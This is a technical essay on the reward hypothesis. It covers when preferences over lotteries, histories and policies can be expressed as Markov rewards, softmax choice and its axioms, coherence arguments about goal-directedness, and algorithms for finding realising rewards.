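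The limit also depends on the discount factor being fixed. Let $G$ be an undiscounted sum of rewards and let the agent's utility be $1-2^{-G}$, which is one of the standard risk-averse functions. If the first step earns $r$ and the rest of the history earns $G'$, then

$$1-2^{-(r+G')} = (1-2^{-r}) + 2^{-r}\,\big(1-2^{-G'}\big).$$

This has the form that Bowling and colleagues require, with a reward of $1-2^{-r}$ and a discount factor of $2^{-r}$. If $r$ is never negative, the discount factor is between 0 and 1, so this risk-averse agent has a Markov reward with variable discounting.

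For other functions $f$ of an undiscounted return, including the running total $x$ in the state is enough. A step that earns $r$ then gets the new reward $f(x+r)-f(x)$, and these rewards telescope to $f$ of the final total, apart from a constant. Haskell mentions work by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott that adds the cumulative reward to the state this way. Abel and Ho point to a 2025 paper by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues on a similar method that can handle goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

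Things are different if the agent maximises the average return minus a penalty for the return's variance. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first gets a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses another reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two chance rewards are equally likely and the penalty is 4 times the variance.

| Policy | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
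| Always choose 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always choose 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Choose the same as the chance reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Choose the opposite of the chance reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy is to choose the opposite of the chance reward, as in the two-step case, except that here the first reward is set by chance. A policy can't do this if the state doesn't record the chance reward. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the objective violates Temporal γ-Indifference and that adding the missing information to the state solves the problem.

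This is right for the optimal policy but not for the policy ordering, because the objective also violates independence. The agent prefers a certain return of 1, which scores 1, to a certain return of 0, which scores 0. If we mix each option equally with a certain return of 0, the first becomes a coin flip between 1 and 0, which scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. The second is still a certain 0, so the agent now prefers it. Therefore no reward function can reproduce the whole ranking of lotteries, even if it depends on the complete history.

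### What an agent could have done

Skalse and Abate also consider *modal* tasks, which are goals about what is possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". An agent can achieve this goal without ever going back, so a record of what it did isn't enough to tell whether it succeeded. Formally, the reward depends on the transition dynamics as well as the state and action.

In any one environment, an ordinary Markov reward can produce the same policy ordering, for example by penalising every state from which there is no way back. But if the dependence on the dynamics makes a real difference, no single Markov reward does so in all environments. Whoever writes the reward for one environment must therefore already know which states are dead ends, even though the learner is supposed to discover this.

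Remembering the history helps only to the extent that the history is evidence about the dynamics. This is the same problem as with the unobserved letters in the previous section. We can average the modal reward over the environments that the agent considers possible, given its history, but the resulting reward depends on the agent's prior. Skalse and Abate argue that modal tasks are still worth having, because an agent trained in an imperfect simulation may be safer in the real world if it has learned to avoid both dangerous states and states from which it could easily get into danger.

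### Rejecting the axioms or enlarging the state

When a goal has no Markov reward, one response is to keep the goal and give up an axiom. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that dropping continuity leads to utilities with several components, which suits an agent that puts safety strictly before speed. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Shuwa Miura that Markov rewards with several components can express more goals than single-number rewards can, but they note that the extra goals violate at least one of the axioms Bowling and colleagues use. Specialised learning algorithms exist for many such objectives. For objectives that are a smooth function of several expected returns, Skalse and Abate suggest a general method that would adjust the policy step by step in the direction that raises the objective.

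The other response is to keep the axioms and enlarge the state. This works whenever the goal has a utility function over finite histories and only Temporal γ-Indifference fails, as in the two-step case and for the couple. In the worst case, the state becomes the whole history and the reward is the change in utility described at the start of this section. Enlarging the state doesn't help with constraints, lowest returns or variance penalties if the reward must reproduce the full ranking, because these objectives have no utility function over histories.

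Bowling and colleagues treat the axioms as conditions on what counts as a rational goal, so they don't see violations as counterexamples to the reward hypothesis. They answer the objection that people often choose irrationally by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of whoever pursues it. A critic can reply that this excludes the hard cases by definition, since an engineer who wants a taxi to be fast subject to a limit on expected accidents does seem to have a goal. But that engineer also has to decide whether the taxi may take more risks on one trip because another trip would have been safer, which would violate sequential consistency.

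A larger state also makes learning harder. With ten possible steps at each point and no merging of histories, there are a million histories of length six. A learner that treats each one as a separate state will hardly ever visit the same state twice, and it can't apply what it learns after one history to the others.

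## Between an objective and a single policy

A larger state means more situations in which the agent has to choose, and a policy settles the choice in every one of them. When the agent acts a fixed number of times, *backward induction* turns a utility function into an optimal policy by starting with the last choice. After every history with one action left, the agent compares the expected utilities of its actions and picks the best. This gives each of those histories a value, which the agent uses to compare its actions one step earlier, and so on back to the beginning. Write $hao$ for the history $h$ followed by action $a$ and observation $o$, and $e(o\mid h,a)$ for the environment's probabilities. Then

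$$Q(h,a)=\sum_o e(o\mid h,a)\,V(hao), \qquad V(h)=\max_a Q(h,a),$$

and the value of a complete history is its utility. (With rewards, $Q$ also includes the reward for the current step, and the discount factor multiplies $V$.)

An agent that chooses between two actions five times and observes nothing in between can face 31 histories, so it has $2^{31}$ deterministic policies, more than two billion. Backward induction finds an optimal policy with 31 comparisons.

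In the two-step case, where the utility is 1 if the two actions differ, the best action after $a$ is $b$, and the best action after $b$ is $a$. Both openings therefore tie with a value of 1, and the agent can open with either or toss a coin. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, prove that, in general, a policy is optimal exactly when, after every history that could occur, it puts all its probability on actions that tie for best. Maximisation therefore yields a set of policies, and an agent that needs a single one has to add a rule for breaking ties.

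### When no policy is best

Backward induction needs a last step to start from. Without one, there may be no best policy. In Mennen's example, first playing $b$ at step $n$ is worth $1-1/n$ and never playing it is worth 0. Every policy, including one that randomises, has an expected utility below 1, so another policy can do better by waiting long enough before playing $b$. For instance, a policy worth 0.99 is worse than one that first plays $b$ at step 101.

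If the process stops after $N$ steps, an optimal policy exists again, which is to play $b$ at the last step. But as $N$ grows, these optimal policies approach the policy of never playing $b$, which is the worst policy. With finitely many actions and observations, Mennen's continuity condition rules this out, and a discounted return with bounded rewards always satisfies that condition.

Agents without a utility function can lack an optimal policy even when they act only twice. In an example from Colaço Carr and colleagues, a light turns green or red with equal probability after each action. The agent wants to play $b$ as often as possible if the history is certain to begin with $a$ and a green light, and as rarely as possible otherwise. At the start, a green light is not certain, so the best plan never includes $b$. But once the agent has played $a$ and seen green, it wants to play $b$. No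 policy is therefore best both at the start and after that history, even though the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

These preferences lack *consistency*, which requires that if lottery $B$ is at least as good as lottery $A$, then mixing each with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the mixture with $B$ at least as good as the mixture with $A$. This is half of the independence axiom, which also requires the converse. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that complete, transitive and consistent preferences guarantee a deterministic optimal policy when there are finitely many steps, actions and observations. The proof again uses backward induction. Consistency ensures that improving the plan for one observation never makes the whole plan worse.

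The theorem doesn't need continuity or the other half of independence, so some agents have optimal policies but no utility function. One such agent compares plans by one expected utility and uses a second only to break ties. Another ranks every plan with some chance of disaster below every plan with none. The theorem doesn't cover the constrained agent in the previous section, because mixing each of two options with a third reversed its preference between them.

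### Softmax choice

Maximisation ignores how close the alternatives are. A traveller who values the ferry at 10 and the train at 9.99 always takes the ferry, and a tiny change in either number can reverse this. A softmax policy reacts gradually:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a')\big)}.$$

The positive number $\beta$, the *inverse temperature*, controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. For the values 10, 6 and 0 from the first section, the probabilities are:

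| $\beta$ | Ferry | Train | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 0.03% | almost 0 |

The values and $\beta$ determine exactly one softmax policy, because tied actions get equal probabilities. But the scale of the utility function now matters. $U_1$ and $U_5 = 2U_1+3$ from the first section represent the same preferences over lotteries, but at $\beta=0.5$ the traveller picks the ferry about 7 times as often as the train under $U_1$ and about 55 times as often under $U_5$. Doubling all utilities has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so choices alone determine only the product of $\beta$ and the utility scale.

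Choices that look random to an observer can come from an agent that makes errors or from one that maximises exactly. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) describes economic models in which each option's value includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. The agent always takes the option with the highest total value. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the observer sees softmax choice.

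A softmax policy also maximises a modified objective. Its *entropy*, $H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi_a\log\pi_a$, is 0 when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Among all ways of choosing, softmax gives the highest value of

$$\sum_a \pi_a\,Q_a+\frac{1}{\beta}H(\pi).$$

Researchers call this *entropy regularisation*. At $\beta=0.5$, the traveller's expected utility is 9.47 and the entropy bonus is 0.80, for a total of 10.27. This is more than the value of taking the ferry for certain, even though no trip is better than the ferry.

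### An axiomatic case for softmax

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom rules out this bonus, because it makes a random choice worth exactly the average of its outcomes, here 9.47. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by separating *chance* from *choice*. He keeps the axiom for chance, meaning randomness from outside the agent, such as the weather or a lottery between fixed plans, and drops it for choice, meaning the agent's own randomising. Having a machine assign ferry, train and bus tickets with the traveller's probabilities is worth 9.47. A traveller who picks with those same probabilities could still change their mind, and Pitis interprets the extra 0.80 as the value of being the one who chooses.

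Four conditions then govern choice:

- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values. This is a version of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA, which Duncan Luce introduced in 1959.
- An action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared from the menu. Pitis calls this *Value IIA*.
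- Better actions are more likely.
- Improving an option never lowers the value of the menu.

Pitis also keeps the usual axioms for plans that don't randomise, and assumes that the agent averages over chance in the ordinary way when it has another choice to make later. He proves that, with at least three actions, an agent meets all these conditions if and only if it follows a softmax policy with some positive $\beta$ and values its choices with the entropy bonus.

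The exponential form follows from comparing three options. Let $\psi(d)$ be the probability ratio between two actions whose values differ by $d$. The ratio of ferry to train times the ratio of train to bus must equal the ratio of ferry to bus, so $\psi(4)\,\psi(6)=\psi(10)$. Exponentials are the only increasing functions that turn sums into products this way.

The entropy bonus comes from building a menu one option at a time. Adding the train and then the bus to the ferry must lead to the same value as adding the bus and then the train. Pitis shows that this forces the loss from removing an option with probability $p$ to be $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1-p)$. At $\beta=0.5$, losing the ferry costs the traveller 4.17 and losing the bus costs 0.01. When we add up the contributions of all the options, they telescope to

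$$V(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big).$$

Backward induction works as before, with this $V$ in place of the maximum.

Exact maximisation violates the third condition, because it gives the train and the bus the same probability, 0, when the ferry is available. So does the common rule of taking the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise. That rule also violates IIA. If a seaplane becomes the best option, the ferry and the train become equally likely, although nothing about either has changed.

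How much the theorem justifies depends on the axioms. Pitis describes Value IIA as a strong assumption that is central to the result, and concedes that his axioms don't explain why choosing is valuable. With only two actions, many other rules satisfy the conditions. The axioms also don't determine the value of $\beta$.

A more practical problem is that adding near-duplicates of an option raises their combined probability. Suppose the train and the bus are equally good, so a softmax traveller takes each half the time. If the bus company adds a second bus that differs only in colour, the traveller takes a bus two times out of three. The menu's value also rises, although the traveller has gained nothing. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, and the paraphrases get 91% of the probability. One remedy is to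 group similar options, choose a group, and then choose within it.

A softmax policy can lack a finite value even when the best policy has one. This can happen because some preferences lead to discount factors above 1. In a one-state example with two actions, the safe action earns 10 with a discount factor of 0.5, and the risky one earns −25 with a factor of 2. The best policy is always to play safe, which is worth 20. A softmax agent sometimes plays the risky action, and each time it does, everything afterwards counts double. Pitis calculates that below $\beta\approx0.38$ the equation for the agent's value has no finite solution. He removes the problem with an axiom that makes the far future stop mattering, whatever the policy.

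### From a policy back to an objective

Converting a policy into an objective that it optimizes is almost trivial. For any deterministic policy $\pi$, we can assign a complete history a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one $\pi$ prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows $\pi$ is certain to get 1, and any policy with some chance of departing from it gets less on average. Alternatively, we can give a reward of 1 for each action that $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for any other. If $\pi$ depends only on the current state, this is a Markov reward. Neither construction requires any knowledge of the environment, because the utility and reward depend only on whether the agent's actions match $\pi$, which the agent controls.

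The two objectives differ after a mistake. Let $\pi$ be the policy "open with $a$, then play $b$ whatever came first".

| History | Utility | First reward | Second reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $aa$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $ab$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $ba$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $bb$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After opening with $b$, an agent with the utility function can no longer get any utility, so it doesn't care what it does next. An agent with the reward function still earns 1 by returning to $\pi$. The rewards therefore single out $\pi$ after every history, while the utility function does so only as long as the agent has followed $\pi$.

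Both constructions also work for an agent that acts forever. For the policy "always $a$", one gives the utility function from the second section that is 1 only if the agent never plays $b$, and the other gives a reward of 1 for every $a$.

### Policies that randomise

A policy that randomises is never the only one with the highest expected utility. If the agent continues optimally after its next action, the value of choosing with probabilities $\pi(a\mid h)$ is

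$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,Q(h,a).$$

A policy's value after a history is the average of its actions' $Q$ values, weighted by their probabilities, so it can equal the highest $Q$ only if every action with positive probability has that $Q$. In that case, always taking one of those actions is just as good as randomising. If a policy gives every action a positive probability after every history, it is optimal under a utility function only if every policy is.

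The argument assumes that the agent can respond to each history separately. The memoryless agent from the previous section, which plays $a$ with probability $p$ at both steps, can't do this. Its expected utility, $2p(1-p)$, is highest at $p=½$, so the coin flip is the unique optimum among memoryless policies.

If the agent follows a softmax policy instead of maximising exactly, there is a simple reward function that reproduces a randomising policy. It is the logarithm of the action probabilities:

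$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

Suppose a traveller takes the ferry on 70% of trips, the train on 20% and the bus on 10%. If we set each option's reward to the natural logarithm of its probability, the rewards are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Softmax choice with $\beta=1$ then reproduces the original probabilities. For any other positive $\beta$, we divide the rewards by $\beta$ to get the same result.

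The construction still works when the agent makes many choices in a row. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the formula for $V$ gives $\log 1=0$ everywhere. No state is better to be in than any other, and the agent has nothing to gain by planning ahead. The policy is also unique. An agent that used different probabilities $\hat\pi$ would score

$$\sum_a \hat\pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}$$

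in state $s$ once we include the entropy bonus, and this is negative unless $\hat\pi$ and $\pi$ are the same.

This method works only if every action has a positive probability, because the logarithm of 0 isn't finite. Deterministic policies instead require exact maximisation and the rewards of 0 and 1 described above. An exact maximiser given the traveller's logarithmic rewards would take the ferry every time.

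Suppose the traveller really does follow a softmax policy for some unknown reward function. van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithmic reward then equals the unknown one plus potential shaping, averaged over the next state, with the agent's own value function $V$ as the potential. This is why planning ahead becomes unnecessary, as it did in the second section when the reference policy was optimal. It also means that the two reward functions give the same difference in expected return between any two policies, so an observer can compare policies without knowing the true reward. The result holds only under the transition dynamics and discount factor that produced the behaviour. (Many other reward functions fit the same policy, and a later section describes them all.)

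### If utility may not mention actions

The constructions above reward the agent for what it does, whatever the outcome. Suppose instead that utility may depend only on what the agent observes. An agent can turn on a green light, turn on a red light, or toss a coin to decide between them, and it always tosses the coin. The expected utility of the toss is halfway between those of green and red, so it can't exceed both. Tossing the coin is therefore optimal only if the agent is indifferent between the colours, and then every policy is optimal, so no utility function over colours explains why the agent always tosses the coin.

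A stricter rule excludes more policies. Suppose a traveller can stay in a town or move on, and goes from $A$ to $B$ to $C$ and back to $A$ forever. Let the reward depend only on the current town, with an ordinary discount factor. If the rewards differ, staying in a town with the highest reward is better than leaving it, so the round trip is optimal only when all three towns have the same reward. If utility may depend on the whole sequence of towns, we can make the round trip optimal by giving it a utility of 1 and every other sequence a utility of 0.

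A similar choice explains how every deterministic policy can maximise a utility function even though some people violate the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers the ferry to the train, but prefers a coin flip between train and bus to a coin flip between ferry and bus. This violates independence if "taking the ferry" is the same outcome in both choices. But a utility function that mentions actions can treat "the ferry, having chosen it directly" and "the ferry, having won it in a coin flip" as different outcomes, so the two choices no longer conflict. If every difference between histories counts as a difference between outcomes, no behaviour can violate the axioms, so anyone who wants a testable claim has to say in advance which differences count.

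### Whether the description is empty

These constructions became part of a dispute about AI. *Coherence arguments* hold that an agent whose choices violate the axioms of rational choice ends up worse off by its own standards, for example by paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. Some people concluded from this that advanced AI systems will tend to be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes being goal-directed as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

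Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion doesn't follow. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his case in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. A system can therefore maximise a utility function without having goals in the ordinary sense. For example, a robot whose motors follow a fixed list of random numbers twitches pointlessly, but it maximises the utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches.

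An agent can also behave exactly like a maximiser without being one. A pocket calculator that returns 42 for 6 × 7 gives the same output as a machine that searches all numbers for the one with the highest score, where the right product scores 1 and every other number scores 0. But the calculator doesn't search, and we need to know the right answers to write down the scores. Similarly, we need to know what $\pi$ does to write down the utility function that gives 1 to whatever $\pi$ does, so that function can't help us predict what the agent will do.

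The *Comment* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace also disagrees with Shah, and says that coherence arguments imply at least a force towards goal-directed behaviour. Another reply is that even if every agent has some utility function, few have a *simple* one. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two actions and observes nothing in between. It can face 1,023 different histories, so it has $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies. Fewer than $2^{100}$ utility functions have a description shorter than 100 bits. With a fixed rule for ties, each of these leads to one policy, so less than one policy in $2^{923}$ maximises a utility function that simple. The claim that an agent maximises one therefore rules out nearly every policy. A typical list of random numbers has no short description, and neither does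 the utility function we built from such a list for the twitching robot.

This reply is right that saying an agent has a simple utility function is a substantive claim, but the claim may not be about goals. If we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, then combining a short program for a utility function with a maximiser that knows the environment gives a short program for the policy. Conversely, a short program for the policy gives a short program for a utility function that rewards it. An agent therefore has a simple utility function exactly when it has a simple policy, up to a fixed number of extra bits. This is true of both a robot that always turns left and a chess program that tries to win.

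The chess program is different because "win the game" also suggests what it would do under different rules, which a list of its past moves doesn't. If the program does adapt to new rules, that is evidence that it has a goal, but a simple description of its behaviour under the old rules doesn't show that it will adapt.

### Planners and rewards

So far the agent has been either an exact maximiser or a softmax chooser. Real agents, especially people, make mistakes that neither model describes. We can describe such an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, a procedure that turns any reward function into a policy. A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ fit a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. For example, a beginner who loses every game of chess might want to win and plan badly, or want to lose and plan well.

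One might hope that the simplest pair that fits is the right one. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that simplicity doesn't settle the matter. Whatever the policy, these degenerate pairs fit it:

- an exact maximiser, with a reward of 1 for every action that $\pi$ prescribes;
- an exact minimiser, with a reward of −1 for each of those actions;
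- a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns $\pi$, with a reward of 0 for everything.

For the first two pairs, all other actions get a reward of 0. All three pairs produce the same behaviour, but with different planners and rewards. The beginner wants to make each losing move if the planner is the maximiser, hates making it if the planner is the minimiser, and wants nothing if the planner ignores rewards.

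The degenerate pairs are about as simple as possible. Given the shortest program that produces any pair fitting $\pi$, we can run its planner on its reward function to get $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into whichever degenerate pair we like. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a fixed number of bits longer than the simplest pair, whatever the policy. The pair we would consider correct, which separates a person's aims from their mistakes, has no such guarantee. It may well be longer, because it also specifies which moves were mistakes, and the policy alone doesn't settle that.

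The fixed number of bits could still matter, and some programming language might make the correct pair shortest, but choosing a language for that purpose requires knowing which pair is correct. Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem either, because the planner that ignores its reward function can run the same computation as the correct planner on the correct reward function, in no more time.

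Observing the agent in more situations doesn't solve the problem either, because it only makes $\pi$ more complete, and the degenerate pairs fit the complete policy as well as any part of it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone can't supply. Watching whether the beginner cheers after a rare win doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because cheering is one more action in the policy, and taking it as a sign of what the beginner wants already assumes something about the planner.

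## From preferences over policies to a reward function

We can make any single deterministic policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 for every action it prescribes. But an agent's designer often has preferences over many policies, and may consider several good enough and some of the bad ones much worse than others. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked when a Markov reward can express such preferences. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she chooses. Bob's environment has finitely many states and actions, and Alice cannot change its transition dynamics, starting state or discount factor. She judges his deterministic policies, which choose actions based only on the current state.

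### Three kinds of task

Alice can state her task in three ways:

- As a *set of acceptable policies*. Every policy outside the set is unacceptable.
- As a *partial ordering of policies*. For some pairs of policies, Alice decides that one is better or that both are equally good. She can leave other pairs open.
- As a *partial ordering of trajectories*. Alice compares sequences of states and actions of some fixed length $N$. For example, she may want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to get halfway within twenty.

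A Markov reward *realises* a task if the returns it gives are consistent with every comparison that Alice made. The relevant return is the expected return from the starting state for policies, and the discounted return over the $N$ steps for trajectories.

There are two ways to interpret a set of acceptable policies. Under the *equal* criterion, all acceptable policies must have the same return and every other policy must have a lower one, so the acceptable policies are exactly the optimal ones. Under the *range* criterion, acceptable policies may have different returns, as long as the worst of them has a higher return than the best unacceptable policy.

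Abel and colleagues use a small textbook grid with a goal and a fire to explain why a task should be able to include more than an optimal policy. The task "take the shortest route to the goal" specifies the best behaviour, but not whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still forever. If Bob never finds an optimal policy, Alice's reward should at least steer him towards harmless failures.

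### What a Markov reward can separate

Suppose Bob alternates between a left state and a right state whatever he does, starting on the left, and can play $a$ or $b$ in each. Let $ab$ now stand for the policy that plays $a$ on the left and $b$ on the right. With a discount factor of ½, Bob's visits to the left state have a total weight of $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots=\tfrac43$, and those to the right state have a total weight of $\tfrac23$. The policy that plays $x$ on the left and $y$ on the right therefore has the return

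$$J(xy)=\tfrac43\,r(\text{left},x)+\tfrac23\,r(\text{right},y).$$

It follows that, for any Markov reward,

$$J(ab)+J(ba)=J(aa)+J(bb),$$

because both sides contain the same four terms.

Suppose Alice accepts every policy except $bb$. This task fails the equal criterion, because if $aa$, $ab$ and $ba$ all have the same return, the equation implies that $bb$ has that return too. It passes the range criterion, because a reward of 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ gives $aa$, $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$ returns of 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0.

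Of the 15 non-empty sets of policies in this environment, 9 pass the equal criterion and 13 pass the range criterion. Complete orderings are harder to realise. Only 8 of the 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties have a Markov reward, because the equation implies that the opposite of the best policy is the worst.

### Two counterexamples

The two sets that fail both criteria are $\{ab, ba\}$ and $\{aa, bb\}$. The first is one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples. In it, Alice wants Bob to play each action in exactly one state. This is the two-step case with states in place of steps. If $ab$ and $ba$ both had a higher return than $aa$ and $bb$, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right. Abel and colleagues note that changing the transition dynamics or the discount factor doesn't help. A more natural task with the same problem is "always move in the same direction"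 on a grid where the state is Bob's position. Alice would accept always going up and always going right, but not a policy that goes up in some squares and right in others.

In their other counterexample, Alice accepts only $ba$, and the environment is different. If Bob plays $b$ in the left state, he never reaches the right one. Therefore $ba$ and $bb$ lead to the same behaviour, so they have the same return under every reward function, and no reward can make $ba$ better than $bb$.

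Bowling and colleagues trace the two failures to different causes. They assume an agent's preferences between policies follow from its preferences between the lotteries over histories those policies produce. Preferring $ba$ to $bb$ in the second environment violates this assumption, because the two lotteries are identical. They see this as a drawback of defining goals by behaviour, because Bob could satisfy Alice only by what he would do in a situation that never arises.

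Alice might still have a reason to care what Bob would do in the right-hand state, since somebody may carry him there or she may be wrong about the dynamics. She can then change her description of the environment so that Bob starts in that state with some small probability. The two policies now produce different lotteries, and a reward of 1 for each action that $ba$ prescribes makes $ba$ uniquely optimal.

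The task $\{ab, ba\}$ instead violates Temporal γ-Indifference, as the two-step case did, because the action Alice wants on the right depends on what Bob did on the left. Bowling and colleagues mention only that she wants $b$ after $a$, but the contradiction also depends on her wanting $a$ after $b$. They cite later work by Abel and colleagues that resolves this kind of failure by constructing a larger state.

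### Making one policy optimal is easy

Skalse and Abate prove an exact condition for the equal criterion. If each state has a nonempty list of allowed actions, the policies that take only allowed actions are exactly the optimal policies for some Markov reward, such as one that gives 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. Conversely, the optimal policies of any Markov reward are given by such lists.

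A single deterministic policy always meets this condition, with one action on each list. Skalse and Abate therefore call the problem "rather trivial" when a task only specifies a deterministic policy that should be optimal. The set $\{ab, ba\}$ doesn't meet the condition, because the lists would have to allow both actions in both states, which would also allow $aa$ and $bb$.

This condition also applies in states that a policy never reaches, whereas Abel and colleagues look only at the return from the starting state. By their standard, Alice can still make $ba$ optimal in the second counterexample, but $bb$ is then optimal too.

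### Finding the reward

For small environments like these, one can check by hand whether a task has a reward function. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm for the general case. It uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that Bob can expect to play $a$ in state $s$ if he follows $\pi$:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi),\qquad J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

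The weights depend only on the environment and the policy, so the algorithm can compute them before it knows any rewards. Each of Alice's comparisons then becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. *Linear programming* is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy such conditions and maximize a linear quantity, and there are fast algorithms for it.

For a set of acceptable policies under the equal criterion, the unknowns are the rewards $r(s,a)$ and a margin $\varepsilon$. Pick any acceptable policy $g_0$. The program is:

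$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \varepsilon\\
\text{subject to}\quad & J(g)=J(g_0) &&\text{for every acceptable policy } g,\\
& J(f)+\varepsilon\le J(g_0) &&\text{for every policy } f \text{ on the fringe.}
\end{aligned}$$

The *fringe* consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. If the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is positive, the rewards that achieve it realise the task. If it is 0, no Markov reward does. (The rewards also need upper and lower limits, since otherwise doubling them all would double the margin.)

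In the alternating environment, the fringe of $\{ab, ba\}$ is $\{aa, bb\}$. The constraints require $J(aa)$ and $J(bb)$ each to be at least $\varepsilon$ below $J(ab)$, which equals $J(ba)$. Adding the two inequalities gives $J(aa)+J(bb)+2\varepsilon\le J(ab)+J(ba)$. Since $J(aa)+J(bb)=J(ab)+J(ba)$, $\varepsilon$ can't be positive, and the algorithm reports that no suitable reward function exists.

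The program leaves out most of the unacceptable policies. With ten states and four actions there are more than a million deterministic policies, but if Alice accepts only one, its fringe has 30. Checking the fringe is enough because, by a standard result, any policy in a Markov decision process that isn't optimal can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without its return ever going down.

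If the program finds rewards under which every acceptable policy beats the fringe, then every acceptable policy also beats every unacceptable one. When we improve an acceptable policy step by step, the path can't leave the acceptable set, because the first policy outside it would be on the fringe and have a lower return. So some acceptable policy is optimal. We can also improve any unacceptable policy step by step until we reach that optimal policy. The last unacceptable policy on this path is on the fringe, and it is at least as good as the starting policy. Every acceptable policy beats the fringe, so it beats the starting policy too.

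Each acceptable policy has at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbours, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, so the program's size and running time grow only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies. (Abel and colleagues' bound on the fringe leaves out the number of states, but this doesn't affect their conclusion.) Polynomial growth is less reassuring if Alice accepts a large share of all policies, because the list of acceptable policies can then be exponentially long.

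For the range criterion, the program compares every acceptable policy with every fringe policy. For the two kinds of ordering, it has one constraint for each of Alice's comparisons. Trajectories are the simplest case because Alice's comparisons specify the states and actions, so the program doesn't need transition probabilities.

The speed depends on letting rewards be any real numbers. If Alice can use only 0 and 1, deciding whether any reward function realises a partial ordering of policies is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The proof turns rewards into the variables of a logic puzzle. Suppose an action leads to one of two end states with equal probability, and Alice ranks it strictly between a certain reward of 0 and a certain reward of 1. Then exactly one of the two end states has reward 1, so the pair acts as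 a true-or-false variable. Further comparisons can encode the puzzle's clauses.

### How often random tasks have a reward

Abel and colleagues used the linear program to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their default environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly drawn transition dynamics. The default task was a set of two acceptable policies. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the dynamics, the size of the set and how much the policies in it differed. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets and tested them under both criteria.

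The expressible share of policy sets was below 100% in nearly all settings, and many sets passed the range criterion but not the equal one. The share fell as the sets got larger and as the policies in them differed more from each other, though these trends may depend on the particular environments used.

If Bob reaches every state whatever he does, Skalse and Abate's condition lets us calculate exactly what share of the sets of one, two or three policies passes the equal criterion. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies, and any single one passes. A pair passes only if its two policies differ in exactly one state, as 324 of the 3,240 pairs (10%) do. Of the 85,320 sets of three policies, 108 (about 0.13%) pass. These sets fix the action in three of the states and allow all three actions in the fourth.

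These numbers don't measure how often designers will run into the problem, because designers don't choose tasks at random. They often accept two policies because the difference between them doesn't matter in some state, and such a pair is more likely to be expressible than a random one.

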